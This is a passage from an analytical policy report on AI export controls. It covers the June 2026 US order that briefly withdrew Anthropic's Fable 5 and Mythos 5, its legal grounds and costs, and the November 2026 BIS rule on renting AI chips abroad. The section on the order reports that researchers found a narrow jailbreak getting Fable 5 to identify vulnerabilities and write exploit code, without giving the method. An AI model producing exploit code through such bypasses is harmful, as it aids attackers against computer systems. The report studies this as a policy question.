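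An average can also hide large differences between tasks. FrontierCode 2.0 gives models 132 tasks from real open-source projects and grades them on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, so a programmer who lost access to Google's model could download one that did at least as well on this test. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of hacking ability in which the British and American governments found a much larger gap. Models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

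Running an open-weight model also takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Storing them takes at least 18 H100s, and users' conversations need additional memory. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, is much smaller. Its 744 billion weights barely fit on eight H20s at 8 bits each. It cost about $0.46 per task on the index at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), but it produced 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 24,000 for MiniMax's best model. A substitute that needs more tokens per task uses more of the chips that export controls are meant to limit.

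Most users would avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run the model for them. A business in China could easily switch to a domestic model for many everyday tasks, as long as Chinese companies have enough chips to serve everyone who switches. A hospital or bank in Europe could also switch to a Chinese model, but it would then depend on a different foreign government, since China may restrict its own models too. Published weights reduce this risk, because a European company that already has a copy can keep running it whatever either government decides.

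## The June 2026 order that treated model access as an export

AI companies' self-imposed limits rested on contracts with their customers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and did not settle whether using a model over the internet is an export.

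### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that narrowly got past them would still fall short of being dangerous.

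The US government had seen the models before their release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share powerful models with the government up to 30 days before launch. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Private testers and testers from the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

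Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which turned up minor, already known flaws. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk".

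Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the main passage, which required Anthropic to have an individual licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the danger.

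The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That evening the company disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model that resists every bypass.

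### The return of the models, 15 June to 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. The company trained a new classifier to recognise the Amazon technique and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

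On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. An annex listed the approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

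The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access, including for Glasswing's foreign partners.

Alongside the release, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting serious bypasses quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Steptoe describes such commitments as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presents them as a mix of existing practice and its own proposals.

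### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, the June letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that particular transactions need a licence because the item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

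The ECRA power is not limited to listed countries, so it could support a worldwide control. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified as emerging, normally after consulting several departments and the public. The EAR provision lets BIS act immediately by private letter, but only against a risk in the countries listed in the provision.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process for emerging technologies. They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and whether other models had the same capability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P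 Global, 2026). That is a reasonable defence of a letter under the EAR provision, but it does not show that the government had identified the models as an emerging technology under ECRA.

BIS had often used is-informed letters to stop American companies from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

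### Whether a model is "technology"

The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. A blueprint for a jet engine qualifies, but a general-purpose model is harder to fit because it is not information about any one product. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name any controlled item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

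The government could reply that the AI Diffusion Rule had already listed the weights of powerful closed models as technology. The rule was unenforced, but that entry was still formally in the regulations in June 2026. It would be strange to call the weights technology but not the model they form. Rozenshtein agrees that weights fit export law best. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so this argument applies only to the foreign employees who handle them.

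The government could also classify the model as software. The EAR provision applies to any item subject to the regulations, so BIS would not need to show that the model was technology. But the government would lose much of the order, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code and so would not cover a foreign student in Boston who only used the software.

A better reply is that a model's answers can count as technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the definition of technology depends on what the information is, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The usual exclusion for published information would not always apply, because a model can combine scattered facts into something new and gives its answer to a single user.

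The article supports this with tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four American developers for information about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need a licence under the State Department's arms export rules. The testers asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers worked, so the tests are better evidence of the legal problem than of the military danger.

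For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the equivalent would be instructions for using or developing controlled hacking tools. That could justify controlling certain answers. Lutnick's letter instead required a licence for the models themselves, which also stopped foreigners from using them to translate a document or fix a spreadsheet.

### Whether using a model "releases" it

Even if a model counts as technology, a foreigner's use of it inside the United States is a deemed export only if that use "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology. Potential access is not enough, and a brief look at an item may not be either. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but does not see the weights, the source code or the model's design.

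BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. So does the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed five months earlier to give BIS the power that the letter already relied on. Both points are weaker than the rule's wording, because an agency can change its reading of its own regulations, and a bill passed by one chamber is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

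The government's more interesting argument is about distillation. If a competitor can train its own model on enough answers from another model, then access does pass on some of the technology. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The possibility of extracting something through hard work has not counted as a release before.

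The comparison is not exact, because distillation has become routine. But distillation takes thousands of answers, and a provider can look for requests on that scale. A single user's ordinary session reveals very little about how a model works. The risk of distillation is therefore a reason to require licences for bulk use by rival developers, but it does little to explain why a Canadian programmer needed one.

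Rozenshtein notes that the government could avoid the problem by treating each answer as the export, since the user receives it. The government would then have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question would depend on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access to technology.

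An order requiring Anthropic to withhold specified kinds of hacking assistance from foreigners would have been easier to justify. It would also have been easier to follow, because the company already had classifiers for such requests.

### Named countries and a worldwide order

The EAR provision on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter applied it to citizens of every country without naming an intelligence service or describing what one might do with the models.

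The best answer to this objection is that model access can be diverted. Goods meant for a Chinese military buyer often pass through a company in a third country, and a Chinese officer can similarly use an account registered in Singapore. Chinese developers had already used fraudulent accounts to reach Claude. Semafor reported that US officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual grounds for fearing diversion.

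However, the provision refers to "specific" exports that carry an unacceptable risk, and a German hospital's use of Fable 5 does not become risky just because someone else might open a false account. The government could cite ECRA to justify the order's worldwide reach, but it would then have to explain why it skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies.

An order this broad would be easier to defend as an emergency measure lasting a few days, while officials worked out which users posed a risk. The second letter was a step toward sorting users by risk, but it came after two weeks and covered only Mythos 5.

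Treasury sanctions would not have been an easy alternative. Some sanctions already forbid providing cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary listing for models above stated technical limits. Unlike with a private letter to one company, every developer would then know whether its model was covered.

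### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion makes software for drafting and managing legal cases and was building Fable 5 into its products. Its developers in Canada would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

Legion filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argues in its complaint that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and claims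 that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are protected informational materials.

Legion stresses in its complaint that Anthropic cut off the service only because the government had threatened it with penalties. Legion needs to show this because a court could otherwise treat the loss as a dispute between a supplier and its customer.

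No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so it has a good argument that a judge has nothing left to cancel. Legion could answer that the department might impose the same order again, and that a control lasting 18 days will always end before a court can decide whether it is legal. ECRA's exemption from the usual court review is another obstacle for Legion. Until a court rules in this case or another, BIS can keep asserting the power, and a company that receives such a letter has to decide within hours whether to comply or risk prosecution.

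### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and that it had shown officials the models beforehand and given them the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the request delayed it by about 12 days. There is no public sign that OpenAI received an export control letter.

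The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing without a law. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June executive order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

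Some official statements support this view. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

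The opposing case is that the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. Export law also does not cover service to Americans at home, so the June order stopped domestic sales only because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners. A developer that could tell them apart might launch in the United States without waiting for approval. The threat of such an order would still matter a great deal to the leading American developers, all of which want to sell worldwide or employ many foreign researchers.

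"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes their position, even though no statute requires approval. They lack the protections of an ordinary licensing system, such as a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government may need to block a dangerous model, but they want Congress to define when and how it can do so.

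### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Companies already block countries by checking IP addresses, phone numbers and payment details. These show roughly where a customer is, though a determined customer can disguise them. Lutnick's order required Anthropic to know where its users were, and also the nationality and immigration status of those inside the United States. An Indian engineer in Seattle counted as a foreign person if she had a temporary work visa, but not if she had a green card.

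To make this distinction reliably, Anthropic would have had to collect and check identity or immigration documents from everyone who used the models. It had no system that could do this in 90 minutes, or even in a few days. Business accounts made the task harder because a company may give one account to thousands of employees in several countries, or build Claude into a product that its own customers use. Where Anthropic sold through cloud platforms, it would have had to rely on the platforms or their customers to check users.

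During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes Anthropic did this to comply. Checking citizenship and nationality would make a future order easier to follow, but would also require companies to hold sensitive documents about many people who pose no risk.

The second letter avoided the problem by approving organisations rather than individuals. A bank on the list could let its French and Indian employees use Mythos 5, and the bank would presumably know who they were. This can work for a hundred or so institutions using a specialised model, but not for a consumer product.

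AI companies face a similar problem with their own staff, many of whom are foreign. Universities and defence contractors handle controlled information under technology control plans, which combine staff screening, restricted access and records of who has seen what. Just Security's article on model outputs recommends such plans for AI companies. Anthropic had no time to set one up for the new order. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees could deny model access to some of the researchers best placed to fix its safeguards.

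### The costs and the security benefit

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". American customers lost as much as foreign ones, although the order did not forbid American citizens in the United States from using the model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. No reliable public figure exists for the total cost. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, which probably kept the loss small for everyday tasks.

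The loss was more serious for people who defend computer networks. The organisations in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and went without it for at least two weeks. On 15 June, 76 cybersecurity specialists, including Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, published an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order. PixelMind AI's *Disarming the Defenders* reports that they argued the order took the best models away from defenders without slowing attackers.

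Some of the order's negative effects continued after it ended. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old one. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The public evidence shows little security benefit from the order. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight other models it tried could also write the one piece of code that exploited a flaw. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the US government has no power to withdraw. If these results are right, removing Fable 5 did not take the reported capability away from anyone.

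Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government has not published its own assessment. Officials may have feared that someone would soon find a broader bypass and gain hacking abilities close to those of Mythos 5, which would have been a serious danger. Lawfare accepts that export controls could be justifiable for a model that might give a hostile actor an advantage against banks or infrastructure. But a licence requirement for foreigners would not stop an American criminal from using the same bypass.

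The order gave the government leverage, and within three weeks Anthropic had improved its filter and promised closer cooperation. Whether this required an export order depends on whose account of the days before 12 June is correct. If Anthropic had refused to act, as Sacks says, the order forced it to. If the company had never received clear evidence of a problem, officials could probably have achieved the same result by sending it the Amazon report and giving it a few days to respond.

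Within hours, one letter to one company stopped people around the world from using two models, which no control on chips could do. The order probably had much less effect on total AI use, because customers had many other models to choose from. Lawfare reports that in 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the traffic among the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

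## The November 2026 rule on remote computing

A BIS rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Most of the customers affected are Chinese. The rule is published and applies to everyone, unlike the June order on model access, which was a private letter to one company.

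### How the rule came about

In August, BIS began mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A scandal over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, then made the issue urgent. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Such sales were legal as long as the chips stayed outside China and Megaspeed had no Chinese parent. The New York Times had raised doubts about Megaspeed's ownership in October 2025, when it reported that the company had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products.

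Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note on US technology controls, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

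On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. It could have done this months earlier without a new rule, but the list only works against companies that officials have already identified. The new rule also requires chip suppliers and data centres to find out who their customers are.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

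### What needs a licence

If a cloud company in Osaka orders 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to rent to Tencent, a server maker in Taiwan that knows about the plan now needs a licence before it ships them. BIS reviews such applications case by case, so it can approve some Chinese customers and refuse others.

If the Osaka company finds Tencent as a customer only after the chips arrive, the server maker has done nothing wrong, but the Osaka company needs a licence before it starts the service. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so a company can make one without moving or selling a chip. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company took no part in the original export.

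The rule puts the licensing duty on whoever supplies the chips or changes their use, so a Tencent engineer who logs in to the machines in Osaka does not need a licence. BIS probably had little choice about this limit, because Congress had not given it power over remote access itself. Some news reports, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), overstate the rule by describing it as treating remote access itself as an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it.

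The rule also appears to leave open the gap CSET found inside the United States. Installing chips in Virginia is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company could therefore rent those chips without anyone needing a licence.

The rule covers the chips on BIS's main control list for AI, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger product with little American content, because the usual minimum share does not apply. The rule does not cover memory sold separately. It also appears not to cover the H20, even though that chip is good at inference, so a Chinese company could rent any number of H20s abroad.

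The rule's stated purpose includes inference, although its opening summary mentions only training. BIS says the rule aims to prevent access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and it gives cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development as examples of the danger. The rule calls advanced models "SI", for super intelligence, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

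### Existing services and the five added countries

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. They have to hold the licence by then, so applying in February would probably be too late. Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive.

Under the rule, a data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". The threat is indirect because BIS's legal position is weak on this point. A data centre that continues an old service does not receive new chips or change the use of the ones it has, so it is hard to identify a transfer. BIS can still refuse it new chips, which matters a great deal to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule contains "contestable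 assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind.

The second main control depends on where the chips are going. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list. The rule also restores older licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

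An exception covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian university needs one even for a single server. The exception does not apply to the first control, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent those chips to ByteDance at large scale.

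The exception makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise. It also gives them a large commercial advantage over local rivals in countries where governments already worry about depending on American technology. BIS is also threatening those governments with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system if they tolerate evasion.

### What 12 million TPP can do

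The licence requirement applies to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without a licence. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion such operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000, so the limit for B200s is 333.

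The table shows what a data centre just below the limit could do. It uses the 70-billion-weight model and 4,000-token conversations from the discussion of memory, and Nvidia's specifications for eight-chip servers. The power figures assume full load, plus 25% for cooling and other overheads.

| | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allowed without a licence | 757 | 757 | 333 |
| Power | 1.2 MW | 1.2 MW | 0.75 MW |
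| Conversations held in memory at once | 82,000 | 152,000 | 86,000 |
| Maximum tokens per second | 3.4 million | 5.2 million | 3.8 million |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster. A company limited to renting 12,000,000 TPP can therefore produce about 50% more tokens with H200s than with H100s.

Real systems fall well short of these maximums. If the H100s reach 30% of their maximum and spend half their time idle or processing prompts, they would still generate about 44 billion tokens a day. That is enough to give 4.4 million people 20 answers of 500 tokens each a day, or to run about 10,000 AI agents around the clock at 50 tokens per second. With a model that needs ten times as much computation per token, the same chips could serve 440,000 people or 1,000 agents.

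The same chips are much less useful for training a leading model. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold Heim and Egan used, would take 757 H100s more than ten years. They could train an older model, though. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and 757 of those chips could provide that many hours in about five months.

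The threshold therefore stops a Chinese company from training a frontier model at a single foreign site, but lets it run a medium-sized service there. This is reasonable if training is the main worry, though it limits deployment only loosely.

The largest known rentals far exceed the threshold. If Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell processors in Japan are B200s, they total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. Chinese companies could reportedly rent a total of 670,000 H100 equivalents, which would be nearly 900 times the threshold.

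These figures exclude smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China itself. At the H100's power use in the table, that would be more than 900,000 chips. If the estimate is right, smuggling has given China at least as much computing power as renting. The threshold for data centres does nothing to stop smuggling, but the licence requirement for the five countries might help, because smugglers need somewhere to send the chips first.

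### Whether selling answers counts as providing computing power

Some cases are fairly clear. If Moonshot rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand to run Kimi for customers in Brazil, the data centre is providing computing power to a Chinese company, wherever the users live. If a Thai company downloads Kimi's weights and runs the model for its own customers in Brazil, the data centre is not providing computing power to a Chinese company, unless the Thai company is really working on Moonshot's behalf.

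The rule's wording leaves a third case unclear, in which the Thai company runs a model on its own chips and sells the answers to Alibaba through an API. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company. Alibaba arguably gets indirect access to the chips, since they process every prompt it sends. This reading also fits the rule's aim of limiting the running of models.

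The case against including API access is that Alibaba receives text and has no control over the machines. BIS has treated renting out capacity and hosting software as separate questions since its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, and it would probably have mentioned API access by name if it meant to include it. TPP is also an awkward measure for API access. It adds up the peak speed of chips, which works when a customer has machines to itself, but an API provider may serve hundreds of customers on the same chip in the same second.

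The second reading seems more natural, but a cautious provider would ask BIS before relying on it. The choice of reading may not matter much for most customers, because their use may fall below the threshold. Alibaba, the heaviest user Anthropic accused of distillation, averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day by Anthropic's figures. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per answer, that is 37,000 tokens per second. The 757 H100s in the example, running at 30% of their maximum, could produce about a million tokens per second. Alibaba would have been using less than 4% of the threshold, or less than 40% with a model ten times as demanding.

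The result could be different if BIS adds up the computing power that one data centre supplies to all its Chinese customers. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If BIS counts customers together, an API with thousands of small Chinese customers could exceed the threshold even if none came close to it alone. So could a cloud provider that rents eight chips to each of a hundred Chinese start-ups.

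### Finding out who the customer is

The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent. It covers a Chinese company's openly declared subsidiary, but it may not cover a start-up founded in Singapore by Chinese engineers and backed by investors from several countries. BIS expects data centres to look into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a minority Chinese shareholder is a reason to ask more questions, though apparently not enough to require a licence.

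Shell companies are a greater problem, as MiniMax's resale of American models showed. A determined customer can hide behind a nominee director and a local address, or rent through a reseller. The phrase "indirect access" covers the reseller's customers, and a data centre operator can't safely ignore obvious signs of a disguise. But if the disguise is good enough, the operator doesn't have the knowledge required for a violation.

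Large rentals are easier for providers to check. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $13 million a year. Few companies spend that much, and a provider would normally check a customer's finances before signing such a contract. It could add questions about ownership with little extra work. The provider would have much more to do if it also had to check whether dozens of small customers were really one large one.

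Customers can also split their work between sites. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A training run spread over several sites would almost certainly link them. Inference is harder to classify, because a company can send each user to the nearest of several independent copies of a model. If the customer directs this traffic itself and rents from unrelated providers, each provider may see only a contract below the threshold.

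Splitting gets cumbersome as a company grows. Tencent would need about 46 unconnected data centres, each with at most 333 chips, to replace its 15,000 Blackwell processors this way. A smaller developer that needs 2,000 H100s would need only three. The rule is therefore likely to constrain China's largest companies more than its start-ups, at least in running models.

### What technical checks can show

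Location checks are the most developed kind of technical verification. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so no chip there could answer a server in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can lengthen this delay but not shorten it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location in this way.

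This would help against smuggling, as long as nobody can extract the key from the chip and someone follows up when a chip stops responding. It does not help against offshore renting, where the chip is where its owner says it is and the concern is who is using it.

To answer that question, an inspector would need the data centre's own records. Billing data show which account used which machines and for how long. Power use can roughly indicate the type of work, since a service for human users tends to draw more power during their waking hours, while a training run draws steady power for weeks. Neither shows who controls an account. Software that can distinguish training from inference would help the inspector little, because the rule treats both alike.

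The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to check. These systems choose which videos or products to show each user. Chinese companies with large foreign audiences, such as ByteDance, run them on the same kinds of chips as language models. BIS exempted them because it sees no comparable security threat, but a company could rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them at night to run or train something else.

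Older recommender systems are recognisable from outside because they spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables and do relatively little arithmetic. Many newer ones use the same basic design as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A data centre operator could ask to inspect the customer's software, but the customer would object to revealing its most valuable code. Some chips can also encrypt a customer's data while processing it, so even the operator's staff cannot read it.

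BIS would therefore have to rely on contracts, audits and cloud providers' fear of losing access to future chips. That may work well with large companies that depend on Nvidia, but it is less likely to work with a small operator that expects to make its money in two years and close.

### Early effects and Rhodium's scenarios

The threat has already had some effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues write that suppliers and investors are holding back from anything related to China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers losing access to rented chips while American companies were making distillation harder.

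SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may move training to China and run their models abroad. This seems plausible even though the rule covers both training and inference, because inference is much easier to split into pieces below the threshold. Training in China would then use chips that could otherwise serve Chinese users, so the rule might slow deployment inside China more than deployment by Chinese companies elsewhere.

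Rhodium Group has estimated the longer-term effects under two policies. In the first, the US government takes a "transactional" approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the second, it strictly enforces the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. Rhodium assumes in both cases that the government closes off smuggling and unregulated renting, and tests each case with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking. The November rule is compatible with either policy, since BIS can approve or refuse each application.

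The figures compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with about 40% less computing power in 2027. By 2030 the reduction is about 70% if Chinese chipmaking stays weak and 40% if it grows strongly. Under either policy, much depends on how many chips China can make.

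Jensen Huang supports the argument that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, but they are unlikely to turn a weak Chinese industry into a strong one, given how China treated the H20 and H200 when they were on offer. If strict enforcement did have that effect, the table shows that the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with a weak Chinese industry. The United States would have a larger lead for a few years and then face a competitor that no longer needed its chips.

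Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. For companies that rent out chips, the first real evidence will come in February, when BIS has to decide which existing services may continue.

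## Electrical equipment and power supply

A government could try to limit AI by refusing to export the turbines, transformers and other equipment that supply data centres with power. This would affect Chinese-designed chips as much as Nvidia's, since both need electricity. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have restricted exports of this equipment to limit AI.

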